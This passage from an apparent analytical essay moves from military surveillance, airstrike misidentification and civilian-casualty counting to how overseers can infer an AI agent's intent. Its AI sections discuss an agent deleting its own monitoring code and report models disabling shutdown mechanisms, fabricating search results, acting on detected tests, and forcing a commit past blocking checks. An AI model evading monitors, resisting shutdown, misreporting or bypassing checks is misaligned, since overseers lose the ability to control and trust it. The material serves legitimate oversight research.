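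An outside estimate comes from *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis, 2014), a study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other agencies. Lewis, who later wrote the dissenting footnote, used public reports to grade operations in Yemen and Pakistan from 2012 to 2014 on whether they killed the senior leaders they aimed at and whether they killed civilians. In Yemen, success against senior leaders fell throughout the period, and the civilian casualty rate rose in 2013 and 2014. In Pakistan, the civilian casualty rate fell in both of those years, but success against senior leaders improved in 2013 and not in 2014.

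These grades record whether each year was better or worse than the one before, so they can't be turned into an error rate either. A strike may also miss a correctly identified target because he left ten minutes earlier. Lewis used the grades to argue against a supposed trade-off between effectiveness and restraint. He pointed to Afghanistan, where the military eventually studied its own incidents and changed its guidance, and both succeeded more often and harmed fewer civilians. He wanted an independent team with access to the operational data to repeat his exercise.

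### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires figures that the US government mostly keeps secret. It publishes some totals of airstrikes, but not how many relied on pattern-of-life analysis or how many people analysts watched and then cleared. The broadest public count, from Airwars, covers more than 91,000 American strikes in seven countries over 20 years. It puts civilian deaths at up to 48,308, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, or at most about one for every two strikes. This ratio measures harm rather than how often analysts were wrong about a target, because it includes both people they mistook for combatants and bystanders nobody saw.

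The count of mistaken killings is also unreliable, because the people who order a strike have already decided that its targets are fighters, and the dead tend to stay in that category unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary. In January 2017 American forces destroyed a building in East Mosul that they thought held four Islamic State fighters. The military later accepted that it had killed eight civilians, but its assessment also listed eight dead "enemies". A survivor, who lost his wife and two of his children, told the Times that he had never seen any fighters there. In a Somali case reported by The Intercept (2019), the military classified the dead as terrorists on the basis of "circumstantial factors" that it didn't explain. One of the dead apparently had no link to al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the campaign targeted.

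Investigators could correct such labels, but they rarely gather evidence on the ground. In the 1,311 assessments that Khan read, they had visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. The unit that carried out a strike often investigated it as well. For the three East Mosul homes, reviewers relied on 82 seconds of video taken after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times. Its spokesman said that investigators may be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. That is true, and it makes the official count least reliable where the military depends most on aerial surveillance.

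All of this probably makes the official figures too low, but we can't infer from it how far off they are or that most targets were innocent.

### The searches for Zarqawi and bin Laden

The method has also found people who had evaded every other kind of search. The 600 hours of surveillance that led to Zarqawi in 2006 began with good information, because interrogators had learned from prisoners about his spiritual adviser, Abd al-Rahman. Aircraft followed Rahman until he led them to a house north of Baghdad. The observers had only to find out where one man went and whom he met, and soldiers were able to check the result afterwards by recovering Zarqawi's body and confirming his identity from his fingerprints.

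The Central Intelligence Agency also searched for Osama bin Laden by tracking an associate. In 2010 it traced one of his couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and watched the compound for about eight months. The household burned its own rubbish and had no telephone or internet connection. A tall man often walked in the courtyard, but the analysts never got a clear view of his face.

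After months of watching the compound, officials still disagreed widely about whether the man inside was bin Laden. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports estimates from 30 or 40 per cent up to 95 per cent, from people who had seen much the same evidence. The surveillance had made it very likely that the compound was hiding somebody, but officials had to judge for themselves how many other people would live like that. President Obama found the discussion of percentages confusing and treated the decision as close to a coin toss.

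In May 2011 Obama sent in a raiding team, which found and killed bin Laden. That outcome doesn't show whose estimate was best. Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would still expect to find bin Laden in two out of five such cases, so a single raid can't separate good judgement from luck. Two famous successes don't give a success rate either, because governments announce the capture or death of a wanted man but have little reason to announce months of surveillance that led nowhere.

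### The Pentagon's report on 2025

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians its operations have killed. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, which reached Congress in August 2026, puts the toll at 153 dead and 243 injured, all from three airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025. The Pentagon's figure for 2024 was two dead, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

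Because the area was contested, investigators didn't visit any of the three sites or interview witnesses. They used intelligence, imagery and public sources. Their account is brief and contains a careless error. For a strike near Saada, the table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, which matches the totals, but the text reverses the two numbers.

Misidentification is hard to measure mainly because the department doesn't give causes for the deaths. The deadliest strike killed 80 people, mostly port workers, at the port of Ras Isa. Central Command said at the time that it meant to cut off the Houthi movement's fuel and revenue, so the strike seems to have hit its intended target. The Saada strike hit a detention centre for migrants. The department doesn't say whether planners had mistaken the centre for something else or hadn't known that migrants were inside.

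Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the Yemen campaign's civilian toll at no fewer than 224, in at least 30 incidents. The department was still assessing 15 Yemen incidents, so the gap between its count and Airwars' may narrow. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for the port and detention centre strikes to be investigated as possible war crimes.

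A larger dispute concerns American attacks in 2025 on vessels in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said belonged to drug traffickers. The attacks killed more than 120 people, and the department counted no civilians among them. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) quotes an official who called the report a "total whitewash". It also reports that a senior officer on the Joint Staff had told a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. The department's count excludes members of the civilian population who, in its view, have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. If the department is mistaken about who was aboard a boat, it can therefore leave civilian victims out of its count, and the count may not reveal the mistake.

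Future figures on civilian harm may be less reliable. Officials told The Intercept that Central Command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one. Africa Command still reports its strikes in Somalia, at least 104 in 2026 by the start of December, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

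### Project Maven in Somalia

A journalist has also tried to find out whether artificial intelligence made American targeting in Somalia more accurate. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in surveillance footage. Its designers also wanted it to combine data from many sensors, track targets and run pattern-of-life analysis. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven reached Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after.

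Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by roughly a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

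Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused this, and the comparison couldn't show that it did. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. The looser rules were in force for the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. There is also no comparison group, and the military hasn't disclosed which strikes used Maven. It may not know, since a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent in March 2026 that it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

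The study does count against the stronger claim that AI made targeting safer, because nothing in the Somali figures supports it. The figures can't rule out, however, that even more civilians would have died without Maven. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, says the technology is critical to protecting civilians.

During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his account. Even if he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the people using it still had to work out who was inside and why they were driving there.

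### The school at Minab

In February 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 (The Intercept) to at least 175 (*Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Senator Reed's office). *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds* (Associated Press, 2026) gives up to 168. In May the head of Central Command told senators that the military had one active investigation, the one into Minab, into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions it had used in the war.

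No findings have been published, so the cause can only be inferred. Children arrive at and leave a working primary school at the same hours each school day, which is one of the plainest routines an aerial camera can record. Analysts who had watched the building recently probably wouldn't have mistaken that for military activity. More likely, the site had been on a target list and nobody looked at it again before the attack, much as planners at Tabqa had relied on reports that were months old. If so, the error at Minab came from too little observation, and the deaths there wouldn't be evidence of how well analysts interpret what they have watched for a long time.

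## Naming the rival explanations before reading the record

An overseer who already suspects sabotage before reading an agent's transcript can find support for it almost anywhere, as the observers in Uruzgan did for their suspicions about the convoy. One precaution is to write down the possible explanations beforehand, along with what else the record should contain if each were true. To do that, the overseer needs to be clear about what it means to say that an agent intended something.

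### Aim, side effect and accident

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected intentional action with the sense of "Why?" that asks for a person's reason for acting. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI systems. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The payout is his aim, and the loss of the car is a foreseen side effect. If the fire also killed a cat that Bob didn't know was inside, that would be an accident. Video of Bob lighting the fire would not show which of these results he intended.

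Roughly, Ward and colleagues hold that an agent intended to cause an outcome if a guarantee that some other action would cause it too would make that other action just as good for the agent. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *a′* an alternative, *o* the outcome, and EU the expected utility, meaning how good the agent expects the results to be by its own lights. The agent intended *o* if, for some alternative,

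EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed).

Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40. Burning the garage leaves him 60 better off, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 100, which is better than burning it, so he intended to get the payout. If something were going to destroy Alice's car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The payout and the wrecked car together would also pass the test, so the full definition requires that the set of outcomes contain nothing unnecessary.

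Under the definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that resists being switched off because it must stay on to fetch coffee intends to stay on. Similarly, an agent that deletes monitoring code to get a blocked, forbidden command through intends the loss of oversight as a means. If the agent deleted the code only because it was slowing a program down, the loss of oversight was a side effect.

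Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when, out of nervousness, he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but not intentionally. Similarly, an agent that would prefer not to be monitored might delete a monitor without knowing what it was.

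### Inferring goals from behaviour

Nobody can look up a language model's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. Let Γ(*M*) be what the agent does in situation *M*, and let *M*ₒ be the same situation altered so that *o* will happen anyway. The agent intended *o* if Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*ₒ), again provided that *o* contains nothing superfluous. The two versions agree for an ideally rational agent that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

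They apply this to an agent that had learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

The method gave a stranger result with GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have recognized what the text was from the added sentence, or that the sentence may have shifted the model's balance between helpfulness and caution. An experimenter who tries to fix one outcome can also change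 the agent's beliefs or goals.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, described a way of predicting a system's behavior that he called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, the best way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win, regardless of what its circuits are doing. Dennett thought that having a goal is just being reliably predictable in this way.

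Dennett's view sets a useful standard for an overseer, because a goal that explains one deletion and predicts nothing else explains very little. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on model forensics, similarly treats motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour in many contexts, because a model may not have one coherent set of motives. One circuit might drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it.

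### The dispute over measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticise a measure that scores a system by how well we can predict its actions by assuming that it is optimising for the goal. A mouse in a maze scores high if it heads steadily for the cheese and low if it wanders at random. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering looks the same as searching. We also cannot infer what the mouse wants from its movements if the cheese is replaced by a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns.

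These two cases are less damaging than they look. The measure's designers had already shown that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect, and an overseer could reasonably take zero to mean that this maze is uninformative and try another. The objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always add another condition to the description of its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

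The answer does depend on which goals the observer thought to try, but an overseer doesn't need the one correct description. It matters whether an agent wanted to remove this monitor or any monitor, because the two goals predict different behaviour towards the next one. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation the overseer cares about, either can go in the report. Leaving out a serious candidate does more harm, because the best remaining explanation may then look better than it is.

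### Misalignment and mistake

The post on model forensics borrows a working distinction from Rohin Shah and colleagues. A bad action is *misalignment* if the system knew the action went against what the user intended and did it anyway, and a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it.

This distinction depends on what the agent knew, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition depends on why it acted. For example, an agent that removes a monitor purely for speed, knowing that its developers would object, did not intend to escape oversight, but its action still counts as misalignment. An overseer should therefore record separate judgements about the agent's aim and its knowledge.

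The remedy depends on why the agent acted as it did. If it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough. An agent intent on subversion would look for a way around the filter, so its developers would need stronger and more expensive protection.

### Seven explanations for a deleted monitor

Suppose an agent working on a company's software deletes the code that monitors its own actions. An overseer could start with these seven explanations.

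| Explanation | What it predicts | Mistake or misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion about what the code did | The agent also deletes similar-looking files that monitor nothing, and stops once someone explains the code's purpose | Mistake |
| Ambiguous instructions, such as "remove anything unnecessary" | The deletion comes and goes with the wording, and one clarifying sentence ends it | Mistake |
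| Over-eagerness to finish | The agent removes whatever blocks the task and spares a monitor that isn't in the way | Depends on whether it knew the user would object |
| Role-play | Dramatic cues in the prompt set the behaviour off, and it disappears from a drab version of the same job | Usually a mistake about whether the harm is real |
| Belief that the setting is a test | The deletion becomes more or less common as the setting looks more or less artificial | Hard to classify if the agent thinks that nothing real is at stake |
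| Reward-seeking | The agent deletes code that would lower its score or expose a poor result, and leaves it alone when nothing depends on the score | Misalignment if it knew the user would object |
| Deliberate subversion | The agent removes monitoring even when that doesn't help with the task, hides the deletion and works around safeguards | Misalignment |

Most of these have precedents among the ten alarming behaviours in the post, all of which turned out to have less sinister explanations. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation, but they stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions out of an excessive drive to complete its users' tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its surroundings as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences.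 Other researchers found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took the action on purpose. These cases were chosen to show that alarming behaviour can be innocent, so they can't be used to estimate how often it is.

A list drawn up in advance would probably have missed the explanation for one of the ten. Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after researchers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, which it had been trained to ignore, but its behavior looked like deception. For this reason, the post treats the chain of thought as the main source of hypotheses. An overseer should still write a first list before reading the transcript, which may make one explanation so vivid that the others never come to mind, but should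 leave room to add to it.

The post also describes an investigation that tested predictions of this kind. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some software and commit the change (save it to the project's history), but errors already in the software blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, the model disobeyed instructions and forced its change through instead of fixing the errors. If it just wanted to avoid the work, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also expected a misaligned model to steer reviewers away from its shortcut, and Kimi didn't do this. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

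That last test is the weakest, because an agent may know that its user would object and still not hide anything. The post acknowledges that the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a formal eight-step procedure for comparing explanations, which Richards Heuer of the CIA set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999).

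1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds, before judging any of them.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
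4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion rests on a few items, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or if someone had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
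8. Say in advance which future observations would change the conclusion.

Heuer thought the third step was the most important because it shows how much of the evidence for a favourite hypothesis fits the others equally well. He compared such evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can conclude that a patient is ill but not with which illness. If an agent writes that removing the monitor will speed up the program, the statement fits confusion, over-eagerness, and subversion with a cover story.

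Heuer also separated unproven hypotheses from disproved ones. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer objected that a country hiding its preparations would have produced the same lack of indications. He advised analysts to keep deception on their list of hypotheses until they had disproved it, or at least searched systematically and found nothing. An overseer should keep deliberate subversion on the list in the same way, but should not count a lack of evidence in its favour. The drone crew over Uruzgan made that mistake with the weapons they could not see.

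### Does the procedure improve judgement?

In 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found that the procedure had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). But most later controlled tests have found no benefit.

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the procedure or to work as they liked. They had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the most probable tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. The trained group was better at considering which facts discriminated between the tribes. But only three of its members used the tribes' sizes,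 compared with 13 in the other group, and Heuer's steps give no guidance on such base rates. Only five trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The others may have been wise to ignore it, because an act "consistent" with two explanations can still be far more likely under one of them, and the rule discards that information.

Real evidence is rarely so tidy. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vague and unreliable reports about people suspected of spraying graffiti. Participants judged whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the procedure gave no more coherent probabilities than those who didn't. The cases had no known right answers, so the experiment couldn't measure accuracy directly.

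The layout of the matrix may be part of the problem. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 161 university staff and students. Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias compared with ordinary text, but a matrix with hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns did. The paper also describes a trial with 191 law students, in which training in the procedure did not change how likely participants thought it was that a suspect was guilty. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the matrix.

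AI systems will do much of this work for overseers, and analytic techniques don't reliably help them either. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models unfinished investigations, including computer failures and industrial accidents, and asked them to propose hypotheses. They also let the models choose from 12 analytic techniques, including Heuer's. Another model rated the hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. Under ordinary conditions, the ratings ran from about 1,290 to 1,650. With the techniques available, one model's rating rose by 88 points and another's fell by nearly 60. The ratings measure how good the hypotheses looked to the judging model, not whether they were true, and they can't isolate the effect of Heuer's procedure.

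The human experiments give no good reason to make overseers follow all eight steps. But participants in the tribe and graffiti experiments were given the full set of hypotheses at the start, so those experiments could not test whether listing hypotheses helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, such as the presence of families in the Uruzgan convoy.

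## What a run of actions can and cannot distinguish

After listing rival explanations, an overseer has to decide how much each action in the record should shift belief from one to another. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied a general form of this problem, inferring a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. They have found a rule for weighing actions, and have also proved that in some situations no amount of watching will reveal the goal.

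### Planning run backwards

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can run this backwards by working out, for each possible goal, what someone with that goal would probably do, and then favouring the goals that made the observed actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, expressed this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

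The last term is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to the goal before seeing any actions. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this environment. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on the list, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

To calculate a likelihood, we have to assume something about how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents are roughly rational, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is higher for actions that reach the goal with less effort. The agent acts at random when β is zero and nearly always takes the best action when β is large.

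To see whether people reason like this, they showed 16 volunteers a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. They described the dot as an intelligent alien and paused the film from time to time to ask how likely each destination was. In some mazes the dot had to go round a solid wall, and the best routes to A and B were the same for the first ten steps. The volunteers rated A and B about equally likely until the routes split. In other mazes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall anyway, it took exactly the same path as before, but the volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the dot had not taken the short cut.

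Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with different assumptions about goals. In a second experiment, volunteers saw a whole path and judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version's output and the volunteers' answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

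| Assumption about the goal | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

These are close fits, but they measure agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the dots had no real goals to check those judgments against. The volunteers also knew throughout that they were watching an agent with a purpose, and in the first two experiments they could see the possible destinations marked. The study is good evidence that inverse planning describes how people attribute goals in a simple setting, but it can't show how accurate people are in a complicated one.

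### Two hundred steps and one choice

When an overseer compares only two explanations, Bayes' rule gives the odds after an observation as the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose an overseer starts with a 1 per cent probability that an agent is trying to escape monitoring and a 99 per cent probability that it is just doing its job. (The starting figure should reflect how common such agents are, which is hard to estimate.) The agent then spends 200 steps opening files, running tests and fixing errors. An agent that planned to disable the monitor later would do the same work to get to that point. If every step is equally probable under both explanations, each likelihood ratio is 1, their product is also 1, and the probability that the agent is trying to escape monitoring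 is still 1 per cent after all 200 steps.

Next, the agent has to make the program faster. It could rewrite a slow function or delete the monitoring code, and it chooses the deletion. Suppose a subversive agent would do this 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and the odds that the agent is subversive rise to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. The overseer has learned more from this one choice than from the 200 steps before it, but the agent is still much more likely to be ordinary.

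The condition that both explanations predict the routine steps *equally* well is strict. If each step were just 1 per cent more probable under subversion, the 200 ratios would multiply to about 7.3, nearly as large as the ratio for the deletion itself. Long records are therefore worth reading in principle, because weak evidence adds up, but nobody can estimate an agent's step-by-step probabilities to within 1 per cent. An overseer who underestimates by 1 per cent how probable each step is for an ordinary agent will get the same factor of about 7 even if there is no subversion.

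### Twenty cues from one report

The overseer also risks counting the same evidence many times. Suppose a file on the agent lists 20 mildly suspicious cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the cues are independent, the ratios multiply to about 3,325, and a prior of 1 per cent becomes about 97 per cent. Independence here means that once we know which explanation is true, one cue doesn't make another more likely.

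But perhaps the first cue was a monitor's report that the agent seemed evasive, and the other 19 came from reviewers who had read that report and repeated it. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and the right answer is about 1.5 per cent.

The general rule is to work out each ratio in the light of the cues already counted. For the second cue, *c*₂, the ratio is

P(*c*₂ | *c*₁, subversion) / P(*c*₂ | *c*₁, ordinary work).

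If a reviewer would have repeated the first report whatever the agent was doing, this ratio is 1 and the cue adds no evidence. Most real cases fall between the extremes. In Kabul, for example, loading containers into a car looked sinister mainly because of an earlier stop. If each of the 19 later cues had a ratio of 1.05 after allowing for the first, the total would be a little under 4 per cent.

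What a run of actions can distinguish depends far more on how the cues are related than on how many there are. An overseer can partly check how they are related by asking, for each cue, whether anyone would have recorded it without the first report.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

The calculations so far began with a short list of explanations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is more ambitious and tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without such a list. Researchers represent the goal as a *reward function*, which gives each situation a number for how much the agent values it, and the behaviour as a *policy*, a rule for what the agent does in each situation.

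Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that there is generally a large set of them. A policy is the best one for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every available action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the observed policy and under action *a*. I is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The formula requires that the agent could never have done better by switching to *a* for one step. If every reward in *R* is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. This is because an agent that values nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another.

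Nobody is likely to explain an agent's behaviour by total indifference. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside this case and another harmless one, in which two reward functions differ only in their units, like prices in dollars and cents. They then give an example of ambiguity that matters, in which an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square *x* and passes through another square, *y*, on the way. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also value *y*, though somewhat less than *x*, and choose the shortest routes that include it. Both explanations fit every journey, so watching more journeys would not show an observer whether the agent cares about *y*.

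Recording how often the agent takes each action helps, since an agent that sometimes picks its second choice reveals how close the options are, but it doesn't fully determine the reward function. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that this is true of such noisy agents even when the observer knows their policy perfectly. Suppose there are 100 situations with four actions in each. The reward function then consists of 400 unknown numbers. The observer sees four frequencies in each situation, but they must add up to 1, so only three are independent. That gives 300 known values for 400 unknowns, which leaves one free number for each situation.

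The free numbers represent how much the agent expects to gain later from each situation. An observer who doesn't know them can't tell whether the agent values something for its own sake or as a route to something else. For example, an agent that keeps copying its own files to another server may value the copies themselves or expect to need them for its task.

### Goals and competence

Both of these results assume that the agent pursues its goal well, or at least that the observer knows how noisy its choices are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and represents all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), and has to recover both *R* and *p*.

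An observer can't tell what an agent wants from its actions alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. If an agent deletes a monitor, it may want the monitor gone and be good at planning. It may equally want to keep the monitor and be so bad at planning that it always does the opposite of what would achieve its goal. Or it may want nothing and delete monitors by reflex.

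Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A reflex agent takes little more code than its behaviour alone, so it is simpler than a realistic account of goals and biases. An agent with reversed goals takes about as much code as the realistic account, because the only changes are a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. This part of their case is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and they had to argue that any reasonable language would give similar results.

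Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove the difficulty either. An agent that wants the opposite of what it seems to want, and always fails to get it, will act the same in every environment as an agent that wants what it seems to want and succeeds.

A confused agent that respects its monitor may take the same action as a competent one that doesn't, so overseers need independent evidence of what an agent can do to tell a mistake from misalignment. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal of this kind by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure a model's abilities on controlled tasks and then look at how far it uses them in pursuit of a given goal. If a model reliably recognises monitoring code when asked to, confusion becomes a less plausible explanation for why it deleted some.

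Even this assumes that the model's goal was to do its best on the first set of tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers have to start with some assumptions of this sort. They pointed out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which they could not do from behaviour alone, so they must already share such assumptions. That is reassuring about judging other people, but less so about judging language models, which may not fail in the ways that people do.

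### Changing the environment

If an observer assumes that the agent is rational, changing the environment can reveal preferences that longer watching can't. In Amin and Singh's maze, the experimenter moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it does value *y*. In another, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, and the agent goes to *y*, which gives the experimenter a rough idea of how much less *y* is worth than *x*.

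Amin and Singh also worked out how few experiments would be enough if the experimenter could rearrange the world at will. Their method has two stages.

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, and keep the winners. Each round halves the number of candidates for the situation it values most. The same procedure finds the one it values least.
2. For every other situation, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds of the gamble until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds give the value of the situation on a scale from worst to best.

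The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of situations. About 50 would be enough for a million situations and an accuracy of 1 per cent.

They then simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand combinations of a single maze and a method for choosing among the goals consistent with the agent's behaviour in it. Even the best combination misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

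Cao and colleagues similarly showed that an observer can recover a noisy agent's reward function, apart from a constant added to everything, by seeing the agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience about the future. A new environment helps only if it separates things that went together in the old one, as when reaching *x* no longer means passing *y*. A thousand runs of the same coding job give an overseer an excellent estimate of how a model behaves on that job, but the same explanations for that behavior remain possible.

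### How long a goal can stay hidden

In the maze with the solid wall, nobody could have told A from B during the first ten steps. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Goal Recognition Design* (2014), measure this with *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an efficient route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it has. The measure depends only on the environment and the possible goals, so an observer can calculate it before any agent has moved.

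Designers can also try to improve this measure by changing the environment. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) illustrated the idea with an airport. If passengers for two gates walk down the same corridor, a guard can't tell which gate they are going to until the corridor divides. A barrier that sends them different ways from the entrance would reveal each passenger's gate at the first step. The gap in Baker and colleagues' wall similarly made the best routes to A and B diverge much earlier.

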